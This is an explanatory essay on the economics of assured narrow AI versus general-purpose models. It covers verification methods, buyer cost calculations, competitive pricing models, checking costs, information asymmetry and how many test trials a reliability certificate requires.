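# Will buyers pay more for verified narrow AI than for cheaper general-purpose models?

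## What is being sold, and why the answer is disputed

Companies sell artificial intelligence in two broad forms. They build and sell a narrow system for a single bounded task, such as finding tumours in X-ray images or forecasting demand on a power grid. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, serves an open-ended range of tasks. The same model can draft contracts, write software and comment on an uploaded X-ray. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes the two by their training, since developers train a narrow system for one task or a small set of tasks and have to retrain it for new ones.

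General-purpose models do far more than narrow systems, usually for less money per task. Some narrow systems instead offer assurance, meaning that someone other than the seller can check evidence that the system behaves within stated limits. If buyers will pay extra for assurance, companies have a commercial reason to build systems that outsiders can check. Otherwise, such systems depend on legal requirements, subsidies or some other incentive.

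Verification means showing, by testing, audit or mathematical proof, that a system meets a written specification. A certificate is a third party's statement that a system meets a named standard. Neither guarantees that a product is good, because the specification or standard may be lax.

Suppose a hospital wants software to flag suspicious mammograms for its radiologists. One supplier offers a program that reads mammograms and does nothing else, at $5 a scan, with a certificate and a record of its error rates on scans that the supplier did not choose. The hospital also subscribes to a general-purpose model that accepts images. That model would read the same scan for 40 cents and write the letter to the patient as well, but nobody has produced comparable evidence about how it handles mammograms. (The products and prices are invented.)

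Narrowness and assurance are separate properties. Plenty of narrow software has no real evidence behind it, and an outside tester can examine a general-purpose model. The two tend to go together because assurance requires a specification, which is easier to write for a narrow system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) observes that a system with one task often permits a definition of safety specific to its setting, while a general assistant may need a definition of harm in general. The specification for the mammogram reader can be a maximum number of missed cancers per thousand scans. The natural equivalent for a chatbot is "never give harmful advice", but whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next.

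### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is the seller's own testing. Modern AI systems are built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers (its weights) adjusted during training. Nobody can tell what the network will do by reading those numbers, so the seller runs it on cases with known answers and counts the errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, which suggests that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But if failures are independent, a vehicle with exactly that rate would have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Having 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take roughly three million miles without one.

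The conclusion also holds only while driving conditions resemble those in the test. Human drivers who grow used to autonomous vehicles may start to drive more aggressively around them, which would make the earlier test miles weaker evidence. Deliberate attackers are a bigger problem because they look for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, made a stronger claim to Canadian MPs in February 2026. He said existing tests can show that the most advanced systems are dangerous but not that they are safe (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026).

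An outside audit prevents the seller from choosing the test and reporting only the flattering results. It can also cover things that test scores don't measure. Krueger told the MPs that independent experts need to know what data and training methods a developer used, what safeguards surround the model, and how the company monitors its use. An auditor, like a tester, still learns only how often the network itself failed on the cases tried, but can learn much more about the ordinary software around it by reading the code and the logs.

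Certification adds a fixed standard to tests and audits. Standards such as IEC 61508 for industrial electronics and ISO 26262 for road vehicles sort systems into levels according to how much reliability the use demands, and a certificate shows which level a product reached. Buyers can then compare products, and a named body stakes its reputation on the result. The certificate still depends on the underlying tests and audits, so one issued to a lax standard can be worth less than a single strict audit. For a neural network, a certificate can attest to a measured error rate and an orderly development process, but not to how the network will behave on inputs unlike any that were tested.

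A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every input the specification allows, including those no tester thought of. This works well for conventional software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system) withstood sustained attack by hired testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

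Neural networks are much harder to verify this way. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, called model weights "completely intractable to reason about". According to the talk, even a small model of a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. There are workarounds, but each has a drawback. Another FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI*, reports a toy case in which an automated method studied a network that had learned to add, wrote Python code for the same algorithm, and proved that the code correctly adds any numbers. The proof covers the code rather than the network, so the code has to replace the network.

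A second route is the neural certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence proves that the system has the desired property and which is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl. If it falls at every step, the system must settle down. Engineers can also leave the network unchanged, add a monitor that checks its outputs and a simple backup controller that takes over when they go out of bounds, and then certify the combination.

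A supplier of the mammogram reader might prove that the program never files a result under the wrong patient and always sends low-confidence scans to a radiologist. The supplier cannot prove that a given shadow is a tumour, because nobody has a formal definition of what a tumour looks like.

### Proofs about the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend proofs about software to cover its effects on the world. The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't, in a form others can audit. Buyers care about the effects of a system's outputs, but without a world model, proofs can cover only the outputs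 themselves.

For an AI controller that sets the dose on an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, with ranges to cover the differences between patients. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day stay under one in a million. The verifier would have to show that the controller's doses keep the risk below that limit for every patient within those ranges.

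A proof about a system's behavior is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If that model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, even a flawless proof over n steps justifies confidence of only (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, confidence falls to about 90% after a thousand steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by the safety they would give, from black-box simulators near the bottom, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models verified as sound simplifications of physical law.

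Critics doubt that the higher levels of verification are achievable. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no one can prove that the symbols match the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified that the lander's software would not fail through bugs of its own, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave the other four-fifths. Biology is harder still to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise argues that a world model only moves the problem, because the supplier must then convince the buyer that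 the model is accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, along with its own uncertainty. One reader of Dickson's essay argued that it attacks the most ambitious version of the proposal. The reader added that proving a DNA sequence harmless to humans may be hopeless, but proving that a synthesis machine cannot make certain listed pathogens is a much smaller task. That seems right, and it favours narrow products because their makers can choose the smaller task.

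Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the most direct attempt to make such guarantees practical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a budget of £59 million for the programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original plan set aside £18 million for machine-learning work on specialised AI, but ARIA dropped that strand. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved so quickly that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive "by default". ARIA also stopped expecting timely international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

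The current version dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents would use to write models, specifications and proofs. Its first applications would be in cybersecurity, which Ammann considers urgent and promising. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections that run power grids and air traffic control. Dickson's objection is also weakest in this area, since a firewall deals mostly with software.

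ARIA's change of course makes the two kinds of product harder to tell apart. A general-purpose model may write the firewall and find the proof, perhaps at a fraction of the old cost, but the power company still buys a narrow, assured product. The company doesn't need to trust the model, provided it can trust the specification and the assumptions behind it. Ammann adds that it also needs good reason to believe the proof applies to the firewall it has installed.

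### Who would want it

Ammann expects unverified AI to cause security failures and to keep people from adopting useful applications "because the trust is not there". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the House of Commons committee that the main barrier to wider adoption of AI systems is that "people simply don't trust them". He blames the industry's habit of making one system to do everything. He argues that developers should instead build tools for particular purposes, such as scientific research or keeping a calendar, and that an independent authority should test them before sale. In his view, safety would then support commercial success, and the economy would gain more than it does from systems designed to replace workers.

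The proposal behind the testimony is "Tool AI". Aguirre wants to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would permit most systems that lack at least one of the three. Tool AI therefore includes more than narrow systems, such as a general model that only answers questions. When a tool acts by itself, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, which a chapter of the same essay, *Engineering the future*, defines as a stated probability of an event and a reason to believe it.

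The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, has also taken up the idea. In August 2025 it published a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers in which advanced but controllable tools deliver many of the benefits people expect from more autonomous AI. Aguirre was among those who gave interviews or comments. The scenario runs to 2035, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it as a starting point for criticism, without predicting or endorsing it. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term, though a member of the project team later said most saw it as an interim arrangement.

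Survey evidence supports the premise about distrust. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 38% of respondents named lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using it, more than named any other barrier. The question covered barriers to use, not how much people would pay to have their doubts removed.

The opposing view is that buyers choose on capability and price, and that assurance sells only where a rule demands it. Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, made the first point to Aguirre at the hearing, saying that demand has driven the products now on the market and that companies are offering individuals and businesses solutions they will pay for. Aguirre answered that some of this is a scramble for market share, and that schools, for example, never asked for software that does homework. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software wherever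 it performs better, but calls it "uncompetitive" as a substitute for generally capable AI, because explicitly written software will not beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

Asked about model rules for regulators, Aguirre said it is hard to build up the business of evaluating and certifying AI because "there's no customer without some sort of regulation". He therefore thinks governments should regulate AI as they regulate medicines, which he expects would lead to better products and wider adoption. An opponent could take his remark as a concession that distrust isn't losing sellers many customers, since they would presumably pay for testing without being required to if it were. Dickson offers a different explanation for the lack of verified products. He argues that proofs of safe physical behaviour would have "tremendous financial and practical value", and that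 examples would already exist if such proofs were remotely practical. If Dickson is right, these products are missing because they are impractical to make, even though buyers would pay for them.

### Premium and rent

Even if Aguirre is right about buyers, it does not follow that selling assurance is a good business. The extra price that a buyer pays for a system because of its assurance is the assurance premium. Whatever part of the premium remains as profit, once the seller has paid for producing the evidence, is the assurance rent. In the hospital's case:

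- The mammogram reader sells for $5 a scan with its evidence and would sell for $3 without it, so the premium is $2.
- The evidence costs the supplier $1.50 a scan to produce, so the rent is 50 cents.

If a second supplier earns the same certificate at the same cost and charges $4.50, the first must match that price. The hospital still pays $1.50 a scan for assurance, but neither supplier profits from it. The $4.60 difference between the original reader and the general-purpose model is a separate quantity, because those two products differ in many ways besides their evidence.

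## The buyer's calculation and how the market divides

The general-purpose model would save the hospital $4.60 a scan, but the hospital also has to count what a missed cancer would cost it. Economists who study product liability call the combined cost the "full price". The version published by FindLaw defines it as the purchase price, including what the maker spends on safety, plus the probability of an injury multiplied by the loss. Buyers who know the risk and bear the loss choose the product with the lower full price, even if its purchase price is higher.

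Applied to the two kinds of AI, the calculation needs these quantities, each per task:

- p_n and p_g are the prices of the narrow system and the general-purpose model.
- r_n and r_g are the probabilities that each one fails.
- L is the loss from one failure, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the buyer, which depends largely on liability law. Their product, s·L, is the buyer's exposure.
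- D is the capability gap, the extra value the general-purpose model gives the buyer, apart from failures.
- K is anything else the buyer saves by choosing the narrow system, such as less checking, cheaper insurance or access to contracts that require a certificate.

A buyer who chooses the narrow system pays the difference in price and gives up the extra capability. In return, the buyer avoids some expected losses and gains K. The narrow system is therefore the better choice when

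p_n − p_g + D ≤ s·L·(r_g − r_n) + K

The rule uses the failure rates the buyer believes, so the buyer won't pay more for a product's reliability without evidence of it. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A small firm that a single failure could bankrupt would pay more for safety than the rule implies.

### A worked example

Suppose an importer needs a customs code for every shipment, and each wrong code costs it $1,000 in fines and delays. (All figures here are invented.) A narrow system costs 50 cents a shipment and gets 0.1% of codes wrong. A general-purpose model costs 2 cents a shipment and gets 0.4% wrong, but it also drafts the letters to suppliers, which saves $1.00 of a clerk's time. K is zero.

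The narrow system costs the importer 48 cents more in price and $1.00 in lost letter-writing, a total of $1.48. It avoids $3.00 in expected losses (0.3% of $1,000), so the importer buys it, and would pay up to $2.02 for it. The break-even exposure is $1.48 divided by 0.003, or about $493. Importers who stand to lose less than that from a wrong code are better off with the general-purpose model. The table shows how the break-even exposure changes as the general-purpose model improves.

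| Change to the general-purpose model | Break-even exposure |
|---|---|
| None | $493 |
| It becomes free | $500 |
| Its extra value doubles to $2.00 | $827 |
| Its failure rate falls to 0.2% | $1,480 |
| Its failure rate falls to 0.1% | No exposure is high enough |

Making the general-purpose model free hardly matters, because it costs only 2 cents. Halving its failure rate would lose the narrow seller this customer, because the avoided loss would drop to $1.00 and the importer would then pay no more than 2 cents for the narrow system. A price cut can never save the buyer more than the price itself, but better capability or reliability can raise the threshold without limit.

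So the collapse in AI prices matters less to narrow sellers than it might seem. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art capability has fallen about a thousandfold. If the importer's 2 cents fell by a further factor of a thousand, the break-even exposure would rise by less than $7.

Exposure is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose that buyers put a dollar figure on each mistake, the "price of error". For medical diagnosis, they use an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, which gives $333 per error. The figure is low because so few errors lead to claims. It measures the doctor's exposure to lawsuits and leaves out nearly all of the harm to patients.

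If an error costs the hospital $333, the $5 mammogram reader looks expensive. To justify costing $4.60 more than the general-purpose model, it would have to prevent about 1.4 wrong readings per hundred scans, even if the hospital had no use for that model's other abilities. Zellinger and Thomson assume that doctors make only about one error per hundred diagnoses. A hospital that counted only its legal costs would probably not buy the reader, but it might if it also counted late treatment, lost reputation or its duty to patients.

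Buyers who worry about errors can also choose a better general-purpose model. Zellinger and Thomson tested six language models on difficult math questions. The "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others, but they were the better buy once a mistake cost more than about 20 cents. Since a query costs only 1 to 10 cents even on the best models they tested, they advise buyers automating serious work to use the most powerful model available. A seller of narrow AI therefore has to beat the most reliable general-purpose model the buyer can get, which may cost many times more than the cheapest one and still cost very little.

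Assurance has value only when a failure does damage before anyone corrects it. *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) models the opposite case, in which users see at once that an answer is bad and ask again. These users choose the model with the lowest price divided by success rate. By that measure, the importer's general-purpose model is about 25 times cheaper than the narrow system, and the difference in reliability hardly affects the comparison.

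### How sellers divide the buyers between them

The rule takes prices as given, but sellers consider each other's prices when setting their own. Suppose one company sells the narrow system and another sells the general-purpose model, with costs per task of c_n and c_g. Buyers differ only in their loss per failure, which is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, M. Assume also that K is zero and that the task is valuable enough for every buyer to choose one of the two products.

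Let δ stand for s(r_g − r_n), the expected saving from the narrow system for each dollar of loss. A buyer is indifferent between the products when the loss per failure is

L* = (p_n − p_g + D)/δ

Buyers with more to lose choose the narrow system and the rest choose the general-purpose model. The narrow seller's average profit across all buyers is its margin, p_n − c_n, multiplied by its share of them, (M − L*)/M. A higher price earns more from each remaining customer but loses those just above L*. Balancing the two gives the narrow seller's best price, and the same reasoning gives its rival's:

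p_n = (δM + p_g + c_n − D)/2

p_g = (p_n + c_g + D)/2

Each best price depends on the other. Solving the two equations together gives the margins at which neither company gains by changing its price:

p_n − c_n = (2δM − (c_n − c_g) − D)/3

p_g − c_g = (δM + (c_n − c_g) + D)/3

Each seller's share of buyers is its margin divided by δM. The capability gap has the same effect in both formulas as an extra production cost for the narrow seller, so if the general-purpose model gains a dollar's worth of useful abilities, the narrow seller is as badly off as if its costs had risen by a dollar.

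This applies the economics of vertical product differentiation, which studies products that differ in quality and buyers who differ in how much they will pay for it. *The Amazing Geometry of Price Competition with Quality Dependent Production Costs* (Pires, Pinho and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard model to Mussa and Rosen, Gabszewicz and Thisse, Shaked and Sutton, and Tirole. In the textbook version in Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Static Competition*, both firms have the same costs. If the least demanding buyer places no value on quality, the better product's margin is two-thirds of the most demanding buyer's valuation multiplied by the quality gap. The formula above gives the same result, 2δM/3, when costs are equal and D is zero.

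The importer's figures show how much the number of competitors matters. Suppose M is $1,000, buyers bear the whole loss, and the cost per task is 40 cents for the narrow system and 2 cents for the general-purpose model.

| Competition | General-purpose price | Narrow price | Narrow margin | Buyers choosing narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller of each | $1.48 | $1.94 | $1.54 | 51% |
| Many general-purpose sellers, one narrow seller | $0.02 | $1.21 | $0.81 | 27% |
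| Many sellers of each | $0.02 | $0.40 | $0 | 54% |

When one company sells verified narrow AI and another sells a cheaper general-purpose model, both do well. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) explains why. In its model, companies decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. When buyers' incomes vary within a certain range, exactly two companies enter. They choose different qualities because identical products would start a price war that left neither with any revenue. Both companies earn more as the better product improves, because a wider gap in quality makes each company's customers less likely to switch to the other.

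If the general-purpose seller halves its failure rate to 0.2%, its share of buyers rises from 49% to 79%, but its profit falls by about 11% because the two products become closer substitutes. A company that sold only to importers might therefore leave its model slightly unreliable. Real general-purpose sellers have little reason to do this, because they sell one model for thousands of tasks. In Mahmood's analysis, which starts from the same fact, such a seller sets a single price for all uses and may give up on some tasks to earn more from the others. It is unlikely to charge $1.48 for a customs code when it charges 2 cents for everything else of that length.

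The case of many general-purpose sellers is therefore more realistic. Competition drives their price down to cost, and the narrow seller's margin becomes

p_n − c_n = (δM − (c_n − c_g) − D)/2

The narrow seller now survives only if δM exceeds the sum of its cost disadvantage and the capability gap. Against a single rival, it was enough for 2δM to exceed that sum. In the example, δM is $3.00 and the sum is $1.38, so the seller meets the condition by $1.62. If the general-purpose models' failure rate falls to 0.2%, δM falls to $1.00 and the narrow seller cannot cover its costs with any buyer.

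When many narrow sellers hold equivalent certificates, their price also falls to cost and the assurance rent disappears, as it did for the two mammogram suppliers. Buyers with more than $460 at stake still pay 38 cents more than they would for the general-purpose model, part of which is the assurance premium. The share of buyers choosing the narrow system doubles from 27% to 54%. Assurance benefits buyers and public safety most in the market where selling it is least profitable.

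Real markets may not reach that outcome. Ellison notes that this kind of price competition, known as Bertrand competition, rests on extreme assumptions, including identical products and unlimited capacity. If one certified seller has lower costs than the other, it can charge its rival's cost and keep the difference. A company that must pay for its certificate upfront also cannot recover that money if its price only equals its cost per task. In Shaked and Sutton's model, even a small entry cost keeps a third company out. Similarly, a second narrow supplier that expected a price war might never seek the certificate, so the first would keep its margin.

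A seller of narrow AI can also offer too much assurance. Pires and colleagues assume that unit cost rises with the square of quality, and find that a company whose quality is too high loses every customer to its cheaper rival. If a stricter certificate adds 50 cents to the cost of a task but prevents only 30 cents of expected loss for even the most exposed buyer, it makes the product less competitive. In some cases in their model, the expensive product sells nothing but still limits the price of the cheaper one, because buyers would switch if that price rose too far.

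All these divisions depend on buyers having different amounts at stake. If they all faced the same loss, the rule would give the same answer for all of them. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) analyses a market of roughly that kind, in which AI raises every less-skilled worker to the same level of ability, so they all value a better model equally. A company with a slightly more capable model can then set a price that its rival cannot match, and it takes that whole part of the market. A narrow seller would face the same danger in a trade where buyers' potential losses hardly vary. Customs coding seems safer, since a wrong code matters more on a container of medicines than on a box of T-shirts.

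Data on language models suggest that buyers choose models by need. Demirer and colleagues studied Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. Programmers mostly used models close to the most capable available, while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Open models, which anyone can download and host, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet they handled less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue (2025) report a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where closed models had about 80% of usage even though they cost six times as much on average. Many buyers evidently pay extra for reasons that benchmarks don't measure. The reason could be reliability, but it could equally be customer support, data security or habit, and none of these models came with assurance in the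 sense used here.

### Adding a check to the general-purpose model

So far the buyer has had two options, but there is a third, which is to use the general-purpose model and check its work. If a check costs v and catches a share d of the failures, the full price of this option is

p_g + v + (1 − d)·r_g·s·L

The full price of the narrow system is p_n + D + r_n·s·L. For the importer with $1,000 at stake, the full price would be $4.02 for the general-purpose model without checks and $2.50 for the narrow system. If a clerk who costs $40 an hour spent 90 seconds on each code and caught 80% of the wrong ones, the check would cost $1.00 and the remaining errors 80 cents, bringing the general-purpose model's full price down to $1.82. The importer would then choose the general-purpose model even if the narrow system were free, because the narrow system's remaining errors and the missing letters cost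 $2.00. If the check took three minutes, the general-purpose model's full price would be $2.82 and the narrow system would be cheaper.

Checking often takes much longer than that. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of realistic office work, models an expert who asks an AI for a draft, reviews it, tries again if it is poor and, if that fails, does the job by hand. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reworks the figures. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task without help and 109 minutes to review a draft. If someone reviews every draft, even a perfect, instantaneous model could make the work only about 3.7 times faster. For GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, Lijo puts the speedup at 1.1 to 3.6 times. Most of the cost of using a reviewed model is the reviewer's time, which a lower AI price does not reduce.

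How much checking is worthwhile depends on the error rate. Lijo treats checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If an error takes c minutes to fix later and R minutes to fix during checking, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above the threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks just enough to bring the rate of missed errors down to 0.85%. A better model whose error rate is still above the threshold therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the final work more accurate.

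Buyers who already check everything would gain mainly checking time from a more reliable narrow system, and that saving belongs in K. In Lijo's model, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same amount of time, about 11.5 minutes in this example, until the buyer can stop checking altogether. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a buyer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A certificate can spare every customer that work, which may be the best argument for buying one.

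Checkers also need to know how often the work is wrong. Lijo had an AI model review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the reviewer was given the true rate, it missed none of the errors. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. The experiment tested a single AI reviewer, but people may behave similarly. Lijo cites a study in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. They finished faster than colleagues without it but were right only 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those colleagues. So a buyer who plans to rely on checking still needs good evidence of the general-purpose model's error rate, and a tester could sell that evidence without a narrow system.

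Small improvements can change a buyer's choice abruptly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or accept the result unchecked. A slight change in the worker's or the AI's skill can move the worker straight from one option to another. A seller of narrow AI whose customers are close to switching could lose many of them at once.

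Automatic checks threaten narrow sellers more than human checks do because they cost so little. The importer could ask the general-purpose model for each code three times and take the majority answer. If the model's errors were independent, the failure rate would fall from 0.4% to about 0.005%, and the full price would be about 11 cents. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used repeated sampling of this kind on a puzzle with just over a million steps. Of the commercial models it compared, the one with the lowest projected total cost had neither the lowest price nor the lowest error rate.

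Errors in real work are seldom independent, so a model that misunderstands a customs rule will probably misunderstand it on all three tries. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Three tries costing 6 cents in total would still beat the narrow system if they removed just 39% of the importer's errors. The narrow seller therefore has an advantage only if most of the general-purpose model's mistakes are ones it repeats on every try.

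A buyer can also save human time by checking only the doubtful cases. Zellinger and Thomson tested pairs of models in which the first answered when its confidence was high and otherwise passed the question to a stronger one. The best first model was Llama 3.1 405B, which did relatively poorly alone but predicted well whether its own answers were right. If the importer's model could flag the 10% of shipments that contained all the errors the clerk would have caught, the clerk's time would cost an average of 10 cents per shipment instead of $1.00, and the full price would fall to 92 cents.

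Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to become the bottleneck as AI work gets cheaper, since people's time is limited. That should help suppliers whose evidence lets buyers check less. The bottleneck could also lead buyers to stop checking, and the paper argues that using unverified AI will often be rational for a company that does not bear the full cost of the AI's failures.

Human checking isn't possible for some tasks. Nobody can review each dose from an automatic insulin pump before it reaches the patient, whereas a clerk can hold a customs form for three minutes to check it. For tasks like the pump's, the narrow system competes only with a general-purpose model that has automatic checks, and the buyer would need evidence that those checks work.

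## Whether buyers can tell assured products from unassured ones

Buyers can act only on the failure rates they believe, and when failures are rare, they learn little about the true rates from experience. Suppose the importer sends 200 shipments a year. With the narrow system, which gets 0.1% of codes wrong, it has an 82% chance of a year without an error. With the general-purpose model, which gets 0.4% wrong, the chance is still 45%. An error-free first year is therefore weak evidence of which kind of system the importer bought, even though their expected losses differ by $600 a year.

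Buyers may not notice a failure even after it happens. Customs officers may never query a wrong code, and a hospital may learn of a missed tumour years later or not at all. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) argues that much of AI fits this description. Users see price and speed immediately, but a fluent legal answer may contain an error that a layperson never discovers.

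### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of such markets. It uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemons" are bad ones). In the model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car would be sold if buyers could see its quality, but they can't. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on offer is likewise worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

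Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* applied the lemons argument to security software. In his example, a market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson thought this explained why bad security products tended to drive out good ones. He also noted that the people who choose a product often don't suffer when it fails. Managers buy from big-name suppliers, even when they know the product is second-rate, because that choice is least likely to get them fired.

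The same thing could happen to the importer. Suppose every supplier of narrow customs software claims an error rate of 0.1%, but some of their systems have a rate of 0.4%. The importer would pay up to $2.02 for a system that meets the claim. It would pay nothing for one that doesn't, because that system makes as many errors as the general-purpose model and can't write letters. If half the suppliers are honest, the importer will pay at most 52 cents, barely more than the 40 cents a good system costs to run. If fewer than 46% are honest, the honest suppliers can't cover their costs. Once they leave, the importer has no reason to buy from the rest. Buyers all use the general-purpose model, although a good narrow system would have saved the importer money.

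One objection is that sellers of security products don't know how good their products are either. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) makes this case against Anderson and proposes a "Market for Silver Bullets" in place of the market for lemons. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The objection probably applies to many sellers of AI too, since a supplier that has tried its mammogram reader on 500 scans knows little about failures that occur once in a thousand scans. Such sellers have to find out how good their products are before they can prove it to buyers.

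### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system fails at rate r and failures are independent, its probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that probability down to 5%, which is ln 0.05/ln(1 − r) trials, or about 3/r. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) give the exact counts. The last column shows how long the importer would take to collect that many trials from its own shipments.

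| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 200 shipments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 18 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 150 years |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1,500 years |

A tester who works for many importers can gather 2,995 cases quickly, but the test is hard for suppliers to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 0.0035%, roughly 28 times lower than the certified rate. Allowing one failure makes the test easier to pass but raises the number of trials to about 4,700.

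Public tests of general-purpose models are mostly smaller than this. Kaur examined eight suites of test questions, most of which check whether a model will produce harmful output. The largest had 2,100 items. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, shows only that a model's failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.57%. Even that figure assumes the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between them, the suite provides about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.

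The formula does not depend on how complicated a system is, so a general-purpose model could take the importer's 2,995-case test as easily as the narrow system could. Bounded tasks have the advantage because they come closer to meeting the formula's assumptions. The most important assumption, as with the autonomous vehicle's test miles, is that test cases resemble real use. If they don't, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's test results in one environment can't be used to predict its reliability in another. A customs tester can draw cases from last year's declarations, but a general-purpose model has no single environment, so each customer's use would need its own test. When Kaur compared two popular test suites with 9,089 real conversations,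 the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones.

Testers must also know what counts as a failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators publicly set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs, then calculate how many trials a certificate requires. That works for customs codes, but an open-ended assistant may fail in ways nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing until the estimated chance of a new kind of failure falls below a threshold. But without assumptions about the inputs, nobody can guarantee a useful limit on that risk before seeing the results, so a supplier can't budget for such a test as it could for a test of 2,995 customs codes.

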